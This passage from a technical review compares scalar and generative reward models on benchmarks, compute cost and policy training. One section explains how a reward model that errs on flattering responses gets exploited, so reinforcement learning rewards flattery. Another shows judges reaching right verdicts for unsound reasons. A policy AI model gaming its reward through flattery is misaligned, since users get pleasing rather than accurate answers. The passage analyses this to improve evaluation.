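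DeepSeek-GRM combines its sampled judgements by adding up their grades instead of counting their verdicts. Each sample can use different criteria, and the sum has finer steps than a single grade from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a filter, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement reached the right verdict. It discards the lowest-rated half of the judgements. The table shows average accuracy across four benchmarks.

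| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One judgement, sampled at random | 67.9 |
| One judgement, always taking the likeliest token | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 judgements | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| 8 judgements, filtered | 72.0 |
| 32 judgements, filtered | 72.8 |

The researchers report that using 32 judgements gives a gain of 3.1 points over one randomly sampled judgement. A developer limited to one judgement would instead choose the most likely token at each step, and the gain over that baseline is 1.1 points.

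Filtering the judgements improves accuracy more than increasing their number from 8 to 32 does, but how it does so is less clear. The filter is a scalar reward model whose input includes the prompt and both responses as well as the written judgement. It might detect flaws in the critique, or it might assess the responses directly and favour the judgements that agree with its assessment. When the researchers kept only the top-rated judgement of the 32, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.2% on tasks with checkable answers but fell from 69.7% to 65.2% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary scalar model from the same study is also strong on the checkable tasks and weak on RMB, which suggests that the filter works at least partly by assessing the responses directly.

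### A scalar model with the same training pairs

That scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM started from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and were trained on the same preference pairs. The table compares the scalar model with a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM.

| Benchmark | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB, helpfulness (pairs) | 83.0 | 80.5 |
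| RMB, harmlessness (pairs) | 51.0 | 76.1 |
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| Reported average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM's lead on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness, where the scalar model scored close to chance. The scalar model did better on pairs of computer programs, which are part of the set with checkable answers. It scored 68.8% on them, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% despite writing an analysis each time.

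The RewardBench result is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The scalar model's reported total is 81.7, but its scores in the four categories average 87.1. A second scalar model, which compares responses in pairs, has a reported total of 87.1, but its category scores average 81.7. The paper probably swapped two entries. If it swapped the totals, the first scalar model's overall average is 70.0, and DeepSeek-GRM has no lead without voting.

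The training also differed. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on general instruction data as well, and on critiques that a larger DeepSeek model had written. Some of its advantage on harmlessness may come from that data rather than from its ability to write.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models need stronger reasoning to do well on checkable tasks. *Reward Reasoning Model* supports this with results from a mathematics test, where its larger model chose the right answer in 94.3% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for DeepSeek-GRM and 73.2% for the scalar model. The larger model started from a different model than DeepSeek-GRM did, but its score shows that DeepSeek-GRM's weakness in mathematics is not inherent to generative models.

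### Whether the written reasons determine the verdict

A model that reasons before giving a verdict computes that verdict from the prompt, the response and its own reasoning. The reasoning can therefore influence the verdict without determining it. The model may have favoured one verdict from the start and written a justification for it.

One way to test whether the score depends on the critique is to change the critique and see whether the score changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues did something similar with their own version of Critique-out-Loud. Averaging over eight critiques raised its accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%, which they attribute to the scores varying little even when the critiques changed a lot. The reward head may have relied mostly on the response, or the critiques may have expressed the same opinion in different words. Replacing a critique with one that reaches the opposite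 conclusion would help to distinguish these explanations.

Training that rewards only the verdict does little to ensure sound reasons. Suppose a model properly checks 40% of pairs and always gets them right, but guesses on the rest. Half the guesses will be right, so 70% of its judgements match the label. If a developer keeps only those judgements, 30 out of every 70, or 43%, rest on a guess. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues found that explanations selected for a correct verdict were often still poor, so they gave Gemini a correct solution to compare against.

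Liu, Wang and colleagues labelled the better response in advance and then asked a model for a judgement. The model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks, because it could give the correct verdict without finding the error.

In the sickle-cell example, RM-R1 reached the right verdict partly for a doubtful reason. It marked down the losing response in part for listing vision loss, which it described as not typical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and vision loss is a recognised complication. Chen and colleagues present this judgement as a success, and a reward of +1 for the right letter would reinforce the doubtful claim along with the sound ones.

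A model's reasoning can also be sound without being reflected in its verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a case in which the model compared two programs and found that neither provided the expected solution. Its instructions did not allow a tie, so its verdict was simply "Assistant 2".

*EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates a reward model's critiques separately from its verdicts by comparing them with critiques written by people. A language model splits the reward model's critique into individual claims, which are then matched by meaning against the human critiques. When splitting the critique, the language model is told not to correct mistakes, drop weak claims or infer a reason from the final verdict. Otherwise, a correct verdict could make a poor critique look better than it is. Agreement with people is still an imperfect test, because a critique may contain a valid point that no person made.

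### What the extra text costs

After reading the prompt and response, a generative model runs another pass for each token it writes, and each pass can't start until the previous one finishes. If the input and the judgement are both 1,000 tokens long, the judgement roughly doubles the arithmetic but adds about 1,000 steps that can't run in parallel. Generating eight judgements from one reading of the input takes about nine times as much arithmetic as scoring with a scalar model of the same size. Actual times depend on the hardware and software.

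The number of judgements can affect computation more than their length does. To choose among 32 responses, a scalar model needs 32 passes. *Reward Reasoning Model* runs a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons, and with five votes on each it writes 155 judgements. *Generative Verifiers* reports that on competition mathematics its reasoning model matched the scalar model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or five. But it wrote 32 chains of thought to check each solution, 160 in total, so it used less computation to write solutions and more to check them.

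Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation limits the use of generative models in large reinforcement learning runs, but expect eight judgements to take little longer than one if they run in parallel. Chen and colleagues propose having the policy write its next batch of responses while the reward model scores the current one. If both tasks take equally long, the scoring adds almost no waiting time. Both proposals shorten the wait without reducing the amount of computation, and neither paper gives a timed comparison with a scalar model.

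Longer reasoning can make a generative reward model more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained and tested versions of RM-R1 with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy improved as the limit rose. But longer reasoning doesn't make up for a lack of training in evaluation. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, used far more tokens than DeepSeek-GRM but scored slightly lower overall, at 84.9% against 86.0%. It did better on mathematics and code (95.6% against 83.8%) and worse on safety (73.3% against 88.0%). However, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 300 examples because of the expense.

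## Direct comparisons of accuracy and of results in training

Writing out a judgement takes far more computation than a scalar model's single pass, and most published comparisons can't show how much the extra computation helps, because the models differ in other ways too. A fair comparison would start a scalar and a generative reward model from the same language model, train them on the same labelled pairs and give them the same amount of computation for scoring.

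Few studies come close to comparing scalar and generative reward models under equal conditions. The comparison between DeepSeek-GRM and a scalar model used one base model and one set of pairs, but the generative model was also trained on other data. *RRC* fixes the base model and the pairs too, but its generative models were also trained on people's written explanations of their preferences, while its scalar models were trained only on the labels. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares quick and reasoned verdicts from a single set of weights, but both kinds of verdict are generative. None of these studies gives scalar and generative models equal computation. An equal-computation test would have to include the options of using the computation saved by skipping the reasoning for a larger scalar model or for more candidate responses.

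### What the benchmarks ask

A benchmark score for a reward model is usually the share of cases in which it picks the response known to be better.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 test cases, about 70% of them from real users' prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. In most cases the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The categories include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("focus") and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another category, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the scores of right answers such as "red" and "green" must differ less from each other than from the scores of wrong answers.

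RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can score responses on substance despite differences in style. It has 1,327 test cases, each with three good and three bad responses to one prompt, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes. The three versions of each response differ in length and formatting. In the hard comparisons, the bad response is longer or better formatted than the good one. The bad responses contain "a small but decisive error", unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal, according to *FastGuide* (2026).

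JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other is plausible but wrong. The same model wrote both, so a judge can't use differences between models' writing styles to identify the correct one.

All three benchmarks supply only a prompt and responses, so they don't test whether a reward model can use a user profile or a source document. Other benchmarks test this.

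The next table shows RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025. It compares the top scorer, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

| Category | Skywork (scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
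| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The judge has a clear lead only in mathematics. LMUnit, the best generative model in these results, averaged 82.1 with 72 billion parameters.

Scores for the same model on RewardBench 2 can vary a lot between papers. Malik and colleagues report 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report the reverse order, with 71.2 for Gemini and 80.7 for INF-ORM. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods on each generative model and reported the better result, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues also report 83.4 for GPT-5. The benchmark still separates strong models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of benchmark results, lists it as not saturated.

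Wu and colleagues compiled results for the other two benchmarks, some of which appear below.

| Model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | Scalar | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Generative | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| J1 70B | Generative | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| BR-RM 14B | Generative | 85.9 | – |
| Fast-Slow 8B, always reasoning | Generative | 88.2 | 72.4 |

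This Skywork model and the Fast-Slow model both started from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B. Skywork used about 20 million annotated examples, and Fast-Slow used 20,000. Fast-Slow, the reasoning model, scores 5.6 points higher on RM-Bench and 1 point lower on JudgeBench. Reasoning can apparently replace a great deal of preference data, but a scalar model with enough data can come close to a reasoning model.

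Generative reward models often have an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because they read both responses together while a scalar model usually scores each one alone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a generative pairwise judge, warns that its RM-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those of scalar models.

### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

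Wu and colleagues trained their model to judge a pair of responses in two modes. The fast mode picks whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" is more likely, and the slow mode reasons before choosing. They trained the fast mode with a Bradley-Terry loss on the two letters and the slow mode with reinforcement learning. The fast mode takes about as much compute as a scalar model, although it reads both responses together.

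A hybrid mode starts with the fast verdict and reasons only if two measures both indicate doubt: a small gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and a high total probability on other tokens. The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Fast | Slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
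| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

The hybrid mode matches full reasoning but is only modestly faster. On one graphics processor, it averaged 19.1 seconds per case, compared with 26.1 seconds for the slow, full-reasoning mode. Only 39% of cases stopped at the fast verdict, which takes about 0.12 seconds.

The confidence measures identify most of the errors that reasoning can correct. Across 14,632 cases, the fast mode made 1,523 such errors, and the hybrid mode sent 1,459 of them (96%) on for reasoning. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have included about 61% of them. The hybrid mode still misses errors that the fast mode makes with high confidence.

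Reasoning also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the slow mode corrected the fast mode in 25.7% of cases but was wrong in another 18.1% where the fast mode was right. Always choosing the right mode would give 90.3% accuracy. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two modes complement each other, but any two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would reach about 90.1%, so the figure doesn't show that either mode is especially good at a particular kind of case.

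A related design, Uncertainty-Router, uses a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters for the first judgement and sends uncertain cases to the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues list its scores as 91.6 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench.

### Model size and sound critiques

Wang and colleagues compared scalar and generative models of different sizes on seven benchmarks. They trained their own generative models with RM-NLHF (reward modelling from natural language human feedback). The scalar row in the next table compares the best model with 8 billion parameters with a model with 70 billion. The other rows compare models with 7 and 32 billion.

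| Models | Smaller | Larger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.7 | 71.8 | 3.1 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 12.8 |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 59.0 | 70.1 | 11.1 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 | 9.6 |
| Generative models' base, before training | 52.1 | 66.7 | 14.6 |

(For the smaller RM-NLHF model, the paper reports an average of 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

Scalar models score higher at the smaller size, but generative models improve more with size. Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models scale less well, but the evidence is weak. The comparison includes only one large scalar model, which came from a different developer and was trained on different data than the smaller ones. The generative models' larger gain may instead come from their base models, which differed by 14.6 points before any reward-model training (last row). Scalar models built on the same two bases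 might also have gained a lot.

The other finding is that a reward model can pick the right response for poor reasons. In one example, the model compares two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers one for its structure. Its choice is right, but a human critique says the other response contains historical errors.

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used the human critiques in the HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model extracts the main arguments from the human critique and the reward model's critique, leaving out minor complaints. It then computes an F1 score, which is high only if the reward model found most of the human arguments and added few others. The researchers checked the method against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. With GPT-5 mini doing the comparison, the method agreed with 86% of the labels. When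 they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was sound, its answers matched only 49%.

By this measure, 44% of the smaller RM-R1's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure can undervalue points that no person made.

RM-NLHF turns this measure into a training signal. During reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 and a right one gets 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. Most preference data has no human critiques, so a scalar model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. Its training continues alongside the generative model's, because its predictions become less accurate as the generated critiques change.

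The bonus raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. It made a larger difference when the models were used to train policies and select solutions. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the RM-NLHF reward model and another with the version that had no bonus. Averaged over four judges, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39%. In best-of-8 selection on programming problems, RM-NLHF raised the share of correct solutions from 77.1% to 86.0%, while the version without the bonus lowered it to 75.0%. They didn't run these tests with a scalar model, so the results show the value of better critiques but not which type of reward model is better.

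### Turning rankings into rewards

In *RRC*, a 3-billion-parameter generative reward model ranked responses significantly better than the matching scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each response, and the generative model's token probabilities supplied it. The policy wrote a reference response by choosing the most likely token at every step. The reward for each sampled response was the generative model's probability of preferring it to the reference. AlpacaEval 2 then measured how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4's. The policy scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning, 30.5% after training with the scalar model, and 31.4% after training with the generative model. Most of the generative model's advantage in ranking therefore did not carry over to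 the trained policy.

With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the generative one led by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed slightly on three of the other four benchmarks.

After a chain of thought, the probability a model gives to the verdict "A" is usually close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion and the verdict only repeats it. Without a chain of thought, the probability can reflect how close the decision is. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought favour response A and 40% favour B. After any one of them, the probability of "A" might be 0.99 or 0.01, but it will rarely be near 0.6. *RRC* measured this with a model that scored one response at a time, and found that 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

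GRPO can make the collapse more harmful. Besides subtracting the group's average reward, the usual form of the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, s, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage. Suppose four responses all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.997, 0.995, 0.993 and 0.991. The mean is 0.994 and the standard deviation is about 0.0022, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing by such a small standard deviation gives tiny differences that may be noise a large effect on training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a similar problem in training a judge with GRPO. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgements chose the same side, so they differed only slightly in calibration. The developers therefore subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation.

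*RRC* instead discards the probabilities and uses only the verdicts. The reward model compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward is its number of wins. With four responses and a consistent ranking, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.5, and the standard deviation is

√((1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) / 4) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12

The advantages are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, but this time they come from six comparisons. Comparing each response with a single reference gives less information, even if the judge is perfect. If two of the four responses beat the reference and two lose to it, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the best response gets the same advantage as the second best.

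Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *RRC* resolves such cycles by collecting several votes on each pair and giving priority to the verdicts with the most support.

Win counts show the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. Any consistent ranking of four responses gives win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the best is much better than the rest or only slightly better. A variant compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from another policy. With eight anchors, a response that is much better than the others might win all eight comparisons while the others win two or three.

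The table gives the results with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

| Source of the reward | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Token probability | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 11.8 | 41.3 |

Extra judging alone doesn't explain the gains from counting wins within the group. In a test with the smaller reward models, the researchers gave the probability method as many judgements as the win-count method and averaged the probabilities. The policy trained this way reached 30.1%, compared with 36.4% for the policy trained on win counts.

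It is less clear how much of the lead over scalar models comes from the type of model. A scalar model's scores also rank the responses, so a program could turn them into win counts with very little computation, but *RRC* doesn't test this. The 8-point gap between the first and last rows therefore combines the effects of the model type, the written explanations, the votes and how the reward is constructed.

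### When the more accurate judge trains the weaker policy

Some training methods can use a verdict without turning it into a number. In online direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy writes two responses, a judge picks one, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used this method to train policies to write stories, so collapsed probabilities could not affect its results.

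The researchers started with pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, labelled by which story had more votes. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on these labels to serve as the reference evaluator, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not trained on. They then had it label more pairs and used those to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges were trained to imitate the correct letter and answered directly, while the others were trained with GRPO and reasoned before answering.

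On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the direct judges did at every size. But when used to train policies, the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The reference evaluator compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings. The table shows the Elo lead of the direct judge's policy, comparing each policy at its best.

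| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct judge (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 |

The average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In three settings, including the one where the reasoning judge did better, the gap was within the margin of error. That margin covers uncertainty in the comparisons but not variation between repeated training runs.

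This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two groups of judges also differed in their training method. Among judges without special training, the reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak. All the judges were generative, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about scalar models.

No people rated the stories, and the reference evaluator may share some biases with the judges that came out ahead, since it also answers directly. In a follow-up, the researchers had a different and larger Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to support either side.

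A comparison among the reasoning judges avoids some of these problems. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was 79.2% accurate on fixed pairs trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Both versions had the same design and training method, so those factors can't explain the difference. The judge may have learned reasoning that worked on human stories but not on the policy's stories, though the researchers didn't test this.

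Policies trained with larger judges were generally better, even when the smaller judge was already as large as the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a direct judge of the same size with one of 14 billion raised the policy's best rating from 1488 to 1719.

A policy with a high rating could still have an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A judge given only two stories for one prompt cannot detect this repetition, whether or not it reasons. It would also need stories written for other prompts.

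### What accuracy on fixed pairs predicts

Suppose two reward models each choose correctly on 90% of a benchmark's pairs, but one makes its errors at random and the other makes them whenever the worse response flatters the user, which is rare in the benchmark. Reinforcement learning with the second model rewards flattery, so the policy produces more of it and the model's accuracy on the policy's responses falls. The benchmark gives both models the same score because it counts errors without measuring whether a policy can exploit them.

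Best-of-N gives a policy less opportunity to do this, because the policy doesn't change. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm, they describe the scores only as a helpful signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies those models trained.

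Other measurements may predict more about training. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered prompts and responses in ten ways, such as adding typing errors or translating the responses, and measured how much each reward model's confidence in the better response fell. With each of ten reward models, they then trained one policy on ordinary data and another on altered data. The more confidence a reward model had lost, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the other (rank correlation −0.881). The loss of confidence therefore predicts how well training withstands altered inputs, but not which reward model trains the best policy overall, because each comparison was between two policies trained with the same reward model. Only three of the 26 models in the wider audit were generative, too few for a useful comparison of the two types.

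The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could give much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A reward model can therefore suit one policy but not another, even though its benchmark score is the same for both. Benchmarks can help a developer rule out weak reward models, but choosing among the strong ones requires trial runs with the policy itself.

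## Giving the evaluator criteria, user profiles and examples

The benchmarks compared so far leave out any information about who is asking or what the developer wants. A scalar model can read this information if a developer puts it in the input, but that doesn't guarantee that its score will change in the right way. A common view is that only generative models can use the information, because a developer can rewrite a generative judge's instructions in a minute, whereas training seems to fix a scalar model's standards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), for example, describes ordinary scalar models as static once trained.

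### Cases where the context reverses the answer

Pitis and colleagues tested this in 2024. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 cases, arranged in pairs. The two cases in a pair have the same prompt and responses, but different contexts that should reverse which of the two responses is better.

In one pair, the prompt is to write a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses vitamin C and the Canadian origin of Hawaiian pizza, and the other discusses sales, consumer choice and supply chains. The first should win if the context specifies nutritional facts and historical data, and the second should win if it specifies the economic impact on the food industry.

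A reward model that ignores the context prefers the same essay both times, so it is right once and wrong once. A score well above 50% therefore shows that the model used the context. On most benchmarks a high score doesn't show this, because a model can often pick the winner without reading the context.

The context was a criterion (one short sentence), a scenario (the user's situation) or a profile (a description of a user that applies to every prompt). For the profiles, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test cases from the viewpoint of five invented users. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Every model in the table scored the two responses separately, so the judges had no advantage from seeing both at once.

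| Model | Type | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | Scalar | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| Mistral RM 7B | Scalar | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| Mistral RM 7B, trained on such pairs | Scalar | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Judge | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

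These models are old now, but the results show that scalar models can use context. Without special training, Mistral RM used a stated criterion slightly better than a judge of similar size did, and UltraRM came within 3 points of GPT-4 Turbo.

The test is easy, however. Pitis and colleagues designed the cases so that the context would determine the answer, and human checkers agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. A model can get many cases right by matching "nutritional facts" in the criterion with "vitamin C" in the response. A scenario gives the same information less directly, and the models without special training scored 10 to 15 points lower with scenarios than with criteria.

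The specially trained model lost only 2 points, but its test cases came from the same source as its training data. A dataset from another research group, which uses varied system prompts as the context, is a better test of how well the training generalizes. On that dataset, the training raised Mistral RM's score from 67.9% to 78.7%, compared with 68.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. So the scalar model learned something more general than the style of GPT-4 Turbo's cases, although about a fifth of its choices were still wrong.

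### Instructions that contradict the usual standard

A good response might cover nutrition anyway, so a criterion about nutrition is easier to follow than an instruction that contradicts what the model learned in training. Pitis and colleagues added a note to ordinary prompts, which said that the user was collecting bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. They measured how often each model still agreed with the original preference.

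The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, and from Preference Bench, a set of synthetic comparisons. A model that fully followed the note would reverse all its choices. GPT-4 Turbo normally agrees with 72.0% of the Chatbot Arena preferences, so its agreement would fall to 28.0% if it fully followed the note.

| Model | Arena, ordinary | Arena, reward bad answers | Preference Bench, ordinary | Preference Bench, reward bad answers |
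|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 46.7 |
| Mistral RM 7B | 77.6 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 50.5 |
| Mistral RM 7B, trained on reversals | 77.2 | 51.8 | 91.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 72.7 | 69.8 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 77.8 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 30.9 |

Being generative was not enough to make a model follow the note. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo followed it most of the time and UltraRM almost ignored it, which fits the common view. But the small Llama judge ignored the note on both datasets, and on Preference Bench it was far worse at following it than the two ordinary scalar models, whose agreement fell by about 40 points. The 70-billion-parameter judge from the same family followed the note well.

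Training on context reversals like the pineapple essays also helped a great deal. The trained model's agreement fell much further than its predecessor's. On Preference Bench, it followed the note about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. But on Chatbot Arena it got only about halfway to a full reversal, so the training did not make it reliable at following unusual instructions.

### Inferring the context and judging within it

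When nobody supplies the context, a reward model has to infer it. Pitis and colleagues divide the model's error into error from inferring the wrong context and error from scoring the responses incorrectly within a given context.

Let Δ_z be the true difference in quality between two responses in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the prompt. The true average difference is

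Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

where the sum runs over all contexts. The reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, written Δ̂_z and p̂(z), so its overall estimate is

Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

To separate the errors, subtract one sum from the other, then add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, which is what the model would estimate if it knew the true probabilities of the contexts:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

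The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum on the right is the judging error, and the second is the error in inferring the context.

Suppose 70% of the people who request the pineapple essay are writing for a nutrition class and 30% for a business competition. The nutritional essay is better by 2 points in the class and worse by 2 in the competition, so the true average difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A reward model estimates the two differences as 1.5 and −1.8, which is fairly accurate, but it estimates that only 40% of users are in the class. Its overall estimate is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.48, which ranks the wrong essay first. The judging error is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the inference error is 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.99. Their total is 1.40, which is consistent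 with the bound because the actual error is 1.28. With the right probabilities, the model's estimate would be 0.51 and would rank the right essay first.

An ordinary reward model never computes explicit probabilities for contexts. The derivation treats its score as if it were an average over contexts weighted by such probabilities, so the bound helps analyse errors but does not describe what the network computes. The bound applies equally to scalar and generative models. When the input includes the true context, only the judging error remains.

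The bound also shows that a more specific context makes judging easier but is itself harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context names the better response, so judging is trivial but inferring the context is as hard as the original problem.

Inferring the context behind a preference can be hard. In an experiment on 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, which raised the trained scalar model's agreement with people only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had preferred, the context it wrote raised agreement to 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because such a context can reveal the preferred response.

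A user's past choices can supply the missing information without revealing the current answer. In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo read some of an invented user's labelled preferences and wrote a profile of the user, which the trained scalar model then used to score new cases. With no profile, the scalar model was right 52.8% of the time. Profiles written from 2, 8 and 32 preferences raised this to 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2%, and the user's actual profile raised it to 80.3%. A developer can therefore combine the two types of model, using a generative model to infer the profile and a scalar model to score the outputs.

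### Finding the relevant facts in a long profile

Real user information is usually longer than one criterion, and most of it is irrelevant to the current question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tests whether reward models can find the relevant part. It bases its user profiles on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes. A full profile has about 200 statements about values and four about style. The style statements cover whether the user prefers long or short answers, simple or difficult language, confident or hesitant claims, and a warm or cold tone.

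The benchmark combines 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 users. It has 24 questions adapted to survey topics, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question that leaned towards opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles. For each user and question, the benchmark has six kinds of pair for each of the four style features, for a total of 288 × 24 × 6 × 4 = 165,888 comparisons.

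For the question about God, the most relevant statement might be "God is not important in my life", which appears in a list that also covers trust in banks, neighbourhood crime and sports club membership. The evaluator should then choose the response that treats secular sources of meaning as equally valid.

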